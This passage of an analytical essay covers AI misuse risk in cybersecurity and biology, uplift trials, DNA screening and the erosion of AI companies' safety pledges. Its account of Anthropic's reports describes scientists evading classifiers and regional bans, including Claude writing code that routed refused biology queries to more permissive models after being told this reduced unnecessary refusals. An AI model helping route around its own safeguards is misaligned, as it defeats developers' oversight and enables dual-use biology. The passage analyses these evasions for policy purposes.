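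The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success does $5 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success would cut the total to $12.5 million. No single measure has to work very well, and none requires control over every AI developer.

The scheme offers much less protection against irreparable harm, because there may be no useful remedy. If there is none, halving both the number of attempts and their success rate would still leave a quarter of the original harm, which could be far too much if a single success is a catastrophe. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation to complement controls on AI models, not replace them, and the risk of irreparable harm is the main reason to keep both.

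### The case for resilience over restriction

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put much more weight on adaptation. They argue that AI changes the economy gradually because organisations take time to build products and reorganise their work. They accept that misuse can happen sooner, since an attacker can use a model without reorganising anything. They propose building resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm.

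In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June export controls did all three. The Commerce Department acted on a demonstration rather than an attack, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the order took effect without any public process.

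They also cite the history of computer security. Fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found far more flaws than a person could. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The restrictions were eventually lifted, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

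The comparison with fuzzers works better for finding flaws than for attacking. A fuzzer can show that a program breaks, but it doesn't go on to take over a company's network in 32 steps. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that past transitions caused harm, such as when teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They want AI-assisted security testing for these organisations and rewards for experts who report flaws in their systems.

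The biggest difficulty for their proposal, as they acknowledge, is that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at all of this. An executive order can take effect in an afternoon, but a programme to protect hospitals can't help them if Congress never funds it. One reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, replied that temporary limits on access might be necessary quite soon because some of the preparations would be hard to finish in time.

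Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but warn against relying on restriction alone. If training suddenly became much cheaper, many people could acquire the restricted capability at once, and any hospital that had counted on the restriction would be unprepared for the attacks.

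## AI in biology and the chance of a global catastrophe

AI-assisted hackers threaten hospitals, but hospitals also have a great deal to gain from AI in biology. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out that shape by experiment can take a laboratory months. Newer models propose proteins that don't exist in nature. Vaccine designers can use such tools to choose which part of a virus the immune system should learn to recognise, and doctors already use AI to look for disease in scans. Much of the benefit is still to come, because computer-designed drugs must pass clinical trials before they can help patients.

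Biology is also dual use. Several countries once pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraine and muscle spasms. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of animal venoms in search of new painkillers and antidepressants. The atlas also contained starting points for molecules that paralyse.

A contagious and deadly virus would spread by itself and do far more irreparable harm than most cyberattacks. This makes biology one of the most likely ways for AI misuse to have lasting consequences worldwide.

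### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology cannot be un-invented. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck more than careful policy.

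In his main thought experiment, "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would need material as hard to produce as plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would be nearly impossible. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people with all sorts of motives would sooner or later destroy cities, and governments would respond with constant surveillance and harsh punishment.

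Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from secretly breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems that involve vital national interests. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

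A weapon can be a black ball even if it is harder to make than the glass-and-metal bomb. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He also considers technologies that reward whoever strikes first, harms that build up from many small actions, and accidents, but AI-assisted bioterrorism is closest to the easy-nukes case.

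Bostrom lists four ways to make such a world safe: restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He expects little from the first two. A general defence against black balls would require real-time surveillance everywhere, possibly set up before anyone invents the dangerous technology. For biology alone he suggests milder measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines.

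He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, just as lawyers say they make bad law.

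Hanson's request for data is fair, and the records of past attacks would be a good place to start. But they might give little warning of a sudden change. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, no trend in past attacks would have shown it before the first explosion. Hanson's second point is stronger, because surveillance against terrorists can expand beyond its purpose and become a lasting catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that his argument is one consideration among several and doesn't settle whether such surveillance is desirable.

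### Nielsen's argument that well-behaved AI is not enough

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen applies Bostrom's idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. He thinks the power such systems would give to whoever uses them is a larger danger than the loss of human control that many researchers focus on.

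He argues that people want AI to understand the world as deeply as possible because this leads to medicines and materials, but that some of the same understanding is dangerous. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also contributed to nuclear weapons. A company can train its AI to keep dangerous knowledge from users, but armies, open-source developers and people who object to censorship will set different limits. An AI built only to understand reality has a single clear goal, while one that must also withhold the dangerous parts depends on rules that people will always dispute. Unrestricted systems are therefore easier to build, and their builders can borrow techniques from the safe ones.

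Nielsen concludes that alignment, the research on making AI follow its developers' intentions, can increase the danger. Alignment methods helped turn erratic language models into popular products, and the money from those products now pays for more powerful models. He doesn't object to keeping AI under control, but he thinks control solves only part of the problem and makes the rest arrive sooner.

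Nielsen answers several objections, including the doubt that anyone wants to end the world. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted, and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. Their attacks killed dozens of people but fell far short of their aims. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

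Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks the best objection to fears of a catastrophe is that societies deal with new dangers as they appear. Governments could control laboratory equipment, screen orders for DNA and use AI to help, much as they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Nielsen expects this to work well for some time, but doubts that institutions will keep up if capabilities jump. Nuclear weapons have surprised experts before. Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. *Which Future?* opens with the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which a bomb designed to yield 6 megatons yielded 15.

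Scientists sometimes stop dangerous research in time. Nielsen describes researchers who were working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Many of these researchers publicly abandoned the work and explained its dangers in the journal *Science*. Such voluntary restraint worked while only a few experts could do the research, but it would not stop an apocalyptic cult with an AI system that could do the research for them.

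The argument that unrestricted systems will spread is persuasive, since this is already happening with open-weight models. The claim about alignment research is more doubtful, because if companies would build powerful AI anyway, less alignment work might leave the world with equally dangerous knowledge and worse safeguards. Nielsen admits that he doesn't know what to do instead, but he favours work that strengthens institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

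### A simple model of the risk

How much access to dangerous knowledge matters depends on how many people could use it. Let N be the number of people capable of making a serious attempt, p the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The yearly risk of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p·s)^N,

which is about N·p·s when the result is small. In the table, each capable person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying each year. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the model works.

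| Capable people (N) | Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Yearly risk | Chance of a century without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% | under 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1% | 37% |

If AI gives 100 times as many people the necessary skill, the yearly risk rises from about 0.1% to about 10%, even if no one becomes more malicious. Civilisation would be very unlikely to survive a century at that level of risk. Cutting the success rate of attempts tenfold would lower the yearly risk to about 1%, still ten times the original figure. To return to the original risk, defences would have to stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

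History provides little evidence about p. If 1,000 people had been capable of starting a pandemic throughout the past 50 years, the assumed rate would lead to only half an attempt on average over those 50,000 person-years. It would therefore be unsurprising if none of them had tried, whether the true rate were the assumed one or a hundred times lower. At the lower rate, even 100,000 capable people would bring the yearly risk only to about 0.1%.

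The model also treats everyone as alike and independent. People who spend years learning virology are probably less likely to attack than people who could get the same skill from an AI in a week, so p might rise along with N. Bostrom notes that one spectacular attack could give others the idea. Such an attack would probably also make governments much more vigilant, as the Cuban missile crisis did about nuclear war.

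### Does AI help beginners in the laboratory?

Researchers can test part of this risk directly by measuring whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, help beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this question. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on their own in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use the internet without AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

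The tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In an analysis added after seeing the results, the team combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a slight disadvantage or with more than double the success rate.

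Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn manual skills by watching someone do them. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The main result is less reassuring than it looks. The team had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The models tested are also more than a year old. On the other hand, an attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did for its participants.

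AI helps beginners much more with biology they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to LLMs raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is about a 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. One long-form virology test showed no benefit.

The models also do very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. But experts wrote those questions, and a beginner in a laboratory may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that, for this reason, people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete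 beginners. If so, the most important trial would recruit biology graduates, who far outnumber expert virologists.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that coding agents can increasingly run specialised biological design software on their own, which opens these tools to more people. Experts can also use agents to test many more designs than before. In the model, the wider access raises N and the extra testing by experts raises s.

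The newest trial is much smaller. Before releasing its Beam model in November 2026, the AI company Reflection compared it with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Participants had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, using only the model they were assigned, and did no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives beginners material help, but also says that the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier and the study was not statistically significant. The trial therefore can't rule out an important effect. Even a perfect comparison with Kimi K3 would measure only how much more help Beam gives than a model whose weights are already public and can't be withdrawn.

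Trials have trouble keeping up with new models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by then the companies had released several newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, so that they don't have to build them while a dangerous model is already in use.

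If the 1.4-fold estimate applied to a whole attack, it would raise the 0.1% yearly risk in the first row of the table to 0.14%. The upper end of the range would raise it to 0.26%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit. That would make sense if beginners accounted for about a quarter of the risk, with the rest coming from accidents and people who already have the skills.

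### Scientists who hid where they were

The biological cases in Anthropic's September report involve working scientists. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about the chikungunya virus, which spreads through mosquitoes and can cause severe pain for months. The project was gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new or stronger properties. It aimed to make chikungunya spread more easily and escape immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

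Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. This was the same platform whose operator regained access within days of a ban. Its developers then made it use other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

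In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its better models, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. The company judged that these gave mostly clerical help. But in about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus.

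Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, but it treats their efforts to hide as a warning sign. This is reasonable, but Claude isn't available in their countries, so a scientist there has to evade the regional block even to work on an ordinary vaccine. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

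The cases are therefore weak evidence about p, the chance that somebody tries to cause a catastrophe, but better evidence about safeguards. Classifiers worked fairly well on the subjects they were built for, but they couldn't distinguish a painkiller project from a poison project when both needed the same research. Anthropic concludes that the most capable biological models should go only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Like the access programmes for cyber defenders, this would leave out researchers without the right affiliation.

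Anthropic has also become less confident that its models can't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says tests clearly showed that models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well short of being able to do so. About a year later, it can no longer say this about its current models, so it has placed stricter limits on biology in the newest ones. Anthropic's uncertainty does not show that the current models can give such help.

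### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts judged 24 risks over the next five years, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming pragmatic measures to reduce the risks.

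One of the 24 risks was the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, both if nothing changes and with the additional measures. Spread evenly over five years, 10% is about 2% a year. Only five of the risks stayed above 10% with the measures, compared with 18 without them.

These numbers cover a category that combines biological weapons with computer attacks, autonomous weapons and other arms, so they include no separate estimate for biology. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a severe computer attack might cause such losses without killing anyone. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is more than a thousand times higher than a million deaths.

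There is also reason to think the estimates are too high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The categories overlap, so the real total would be lower, but probably few of the experts would endorse a figure near that. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was about 3%. The survey is more useful for its ranking of the risks, which places deliberate attacks among the few that experts don't expect ordinary precautions to control.

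The evidence does not show that a biological catastrophe is probable in the next few years. The best trial found at most a modest benefit for beginners, and no published case shows AI helping someone carry out a biological attack. But the models have improved a great deal since that trial, and keeping the risk constant will require stronger defences as N and s grow.

### Defences outside the AI model

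Some of these defences work even if an attacker has an unrestricted AI model. A person who wants to make a virus generally needs DNA, and many laboratories order theirs from specialised companies. Responsible suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This makes it harder for someone who knows how to make a weapon to get the material for it, as the scarcity of plutonium does for nuclear bombs.

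AI can weaken the barrier by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the one on the list. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft, working with DNA suppliers and biosecurity specialists, published a test of this in *Science*. They used AI to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through several screening programs, some of which missed many of them. The team warned the developers before publishing, and the improved programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work.

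The team made this repair before any known attack, but the remaining 3% shows that screening can't be the only defence. The team also never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. A more basic problem is that no worldwide law requires every supplier to screen, and a customer refused by one company can try another. Buyers could also avoid suppliers altogether by using machines that make DNA in their own laboratories, which is why Bostrom would prefer a few monitored providers.

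Developers can also keep dangerous data out of the training of biological design models, as they can with language models. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA from a huge range of species but left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This makes the model less useful to people studying those viruses, including vaccine researchers. Further training may also undo the protection, as with language models.

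If prevention fails, early detection limits the damage. Public health agencies can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers without knowing which disease to expect. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner will have infected about one thirty-second as many people when the response begins.

Protective equipment also works against unfamiliar diseases, because a good respirator filters particles whatever virus they carry. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that number starts at 3, measures that prevent 70% of transmission bring it to 0.9. For a virus as contagious as measles, the number starts at about 15, so the measures would have to prevent more than 93% of transmission. Masks alone are unlikely to achieve this across a whole population, but they could keep hospital staff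 and power-station operators at work while everyone else stays at home.

Vaccines take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines to complete large trials received authorisation about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. AI could speed up vaccine design, but design was already quick in 2020, and testing and manufacturing took most of the time.

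The effects of these measures multiply, as those of defences against cybercrime do. If screening, detection and protective equipment each halved the chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe, the 9.5% yearly risk in the table would fall to about 1.2%. Detection, equipment and vaccines would also save lives in natural pandemics, so governments have good reason to pay for them even if Hanson is right that the world is no more vulnerable than it used to be.

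## Company pledges, charters and the laws that followed

The classifiers that blocked the chikungunya grant application stem from a voluntary pledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous AI capabilities. The company built the classifiers to meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Because Anthropic wrote these rules, it can change them, as can any other company whose limits rest on a pledge.

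### Three pledges that ended

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version still prohibited harming people, with weapons as an example, but dropped the general military ban. OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made it widely known. The company said it wanted clear principles that people could remember. It was also working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed this.

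Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, objected that the old rule banned a whole field while the new one emphasised flexibility and obeying the law. Much of what armies do is lawful, so a requirement to obey the law would still permit it. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman thought the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. The old ban was in the policy by March 2023, so it lasted at least nine months, but it may not have restrained much in that time. In 2023 OpenAI wouldn't tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

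Google's AI pledge lasted more than six years. In June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, chief executive Sundar Pichai listed applications the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, they included weapons and other technologies meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In the replacement, quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

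Fortune (2025) reported that Google's executives pointed to global competition and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". In a letter, Senator Markey's office criticised the new language as vague. Employees could tell from the old list which contracts to turn down, but reasonable people could disagree about whether oversight was appropriate, as the new language requires.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's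 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped and others didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also found its capability thresholds harder to apply than expected, because its models did well on quick biology tests but no test showed that they were dangerous. Some of the planned safeguards were also more than any one company could achieve alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is currently impossible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

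The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise it and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He concedes that the policy could easily have seemed more binding than it was.

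The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the clause broadened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let it do so if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore weakened the pledge well before dropping it, though few people noticed.

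Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy at first but later preferred it to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies, many of which copied Anthropic's policy, will weaken theirs too without adding the public reports that Anthropic introduced.

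| Pledge | In place from | Ended | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no military use | March 2023 or earlier | January 2024 | at least 9 months |
| Google: no weapons or abusive surveillance | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| Anthropic: pause without adequate safeguards | September 2023 | February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |

The three pledges lasted about ten years combined before ending, which implies a hazard rate of roughly 30% a year. That rate is too high for pledges in general, because these three are famous for having ended. A fair estimate would need a list of every pledge made since 2018, including those that nobody has had a reason to break.

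### Promises kept, and a pause without a pledge

Anthropic kept some of its promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the policy's update page. It also aimed to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August.

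Most of these are promises to publish or build something. Keeping them takes staff time, whereas a company that keeps a promise to stop selling or training a model can lose its position in the market. The biological filters are a partial exception because they turn away paying customers, but Anthropic has kept and extended them.

Smaller changes went in both directions. In May 2025, the month the stronger security standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer required protecting models from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk in question. In the first year of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company finished one round of tests three days late, reported the lapse itself, and then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In February 2026 it promised to show unredacted risk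 reports to all staff with regular clearance. By July, the policy required it to show them to at least 200 employees, because some details had become too sensitive to share more widely. Each change has a sensible explanation, but a reader who sees only the latest version wouldn't know how much had changed.

Nine months after it gave up the pledge to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the decision on 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that more than 100 additional employees were moving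 to safety work.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could verify the pause, since nobody else saw the original date and the company decides when the safety work is good enough to resume. It nevertheless accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors therefore had better assurance about the pause than the public did. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its list of announcements.

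The episode shows that a company can act cautiously without having promised to. But a customer or a government can't base plans on caution that depends on the current management's judgement.

### OpenAI's charter and the non-profit

OpenAI's founders tried to make their purpose harder to change than a published policy. They founded it in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building AGI first. In 2019, needing far more money for computing, OpenAI created a company under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times what they put in.

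The non-profit's board had complete legal control of OpenAI. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The board's legal right to dismiss him was undisputed, but it gave the board little power over employees who could take the company's knowledge elsewhere.

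In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would have given up control. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, OpenAI had to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. After talks with both, it announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. The recapitalisation, completed that October, abolished the cap on profits, which had lasted about six and a half years. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

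The attorneys general attached conditions. The Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. The directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders, when they decide safety and security issues. A committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release, and its chair does not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its structure.

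These conditions are stronger than a pledge because OpenAI can't drop them on its own and officials can sue to enforce them. Their weak point is that almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the deal closed, so in most disputes they would be supervising themselves. The events of 2023 also suggest that a Foundation that opposed both the staff and the largest investors might lose the company even if it won in court.

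Private individuals have less power to enforce a charity's purpose. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its founding mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and the company completed the restructuring seven months later.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. It designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company, to choose a majority of the directors over time. Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

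The Trust had a limited part in the decision to drop the pause pledge. The board approves changes to the scaling policy "in consultation with" the trustees, so they can object but not veto. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trustees the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, and the company must now brief them regularly. The trustees can also end the company's annual report on its public mission with their own commentary (Anthropic, 2026).

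The OpenAI Foundation and the Trust both act mainly by choosing directors. The Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it oversees, which gives it money for charity but also a reason to want high profits. The trustees have no such stake, but no attorney general negotiated their powers, since Anthropic was never a charity. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had predicted that a listing would inevitably weaken the company's governance. The prediction is plausible because public shareholders can sell their shares, sue and vote, though a listed company must also disclose more.

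### Scoring voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight commitments negotiated by the White House, including outside testing and protection of model weights. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned each commitment into a checklist and scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was 52%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 may protect their weights without saying so, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. The study measures whether outsiders can tell that a company kept its word, and on average they couldn't for about half of the promised conduct.

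### Why competition wears down a single company's pledge

Explaining Anthropic's retreat, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two AI companies each earn 50, and a safety limit costs a company 3. If one company drops its limit while the other keeps it, it takes 20 in business from its rival. Each company without a limit also causes scandals and accidents that cost both companies 5.

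| | Rival keeps its limit | Rival drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its limit | earns 47 | earns 22 |
| Company drops its limit | earns 65 | earns 40 |

Whatever its rival does, a company earns 18 more by dropping its limit. So both drop it and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 47 if both had kept it. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or careless.

A binding rule changes the result if breaking it costs a company more than 18 on average. If regulators catch half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 36. A fine of 5 would be too small to change what the companies do.

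In its new policy, Anthropic tries to get some of the same effect without a law, by making promises that depend on its rivals. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. It acknowledges that it often won't have the information to tell whether either condition holds. When Anthropic made a similar conditional offer in June, Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse.

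Competition can also spread responsible practices. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he claims those companies then become much more interested in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first version, and they are now among 11 companies that have done so. This seems to work for practices that attract staff and are only a modest burden on the company, but it did not preserve the pledge to pause.

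American nuclear exporters had the same problem after 1978, but the law that made their customers accept full inspection stayed in force for the 14 years it took the other main suppliers to adopt the same rule. An American reactor company that was losing orders might well have abandoned a voluntary promise, but it couldn't repeal a law.

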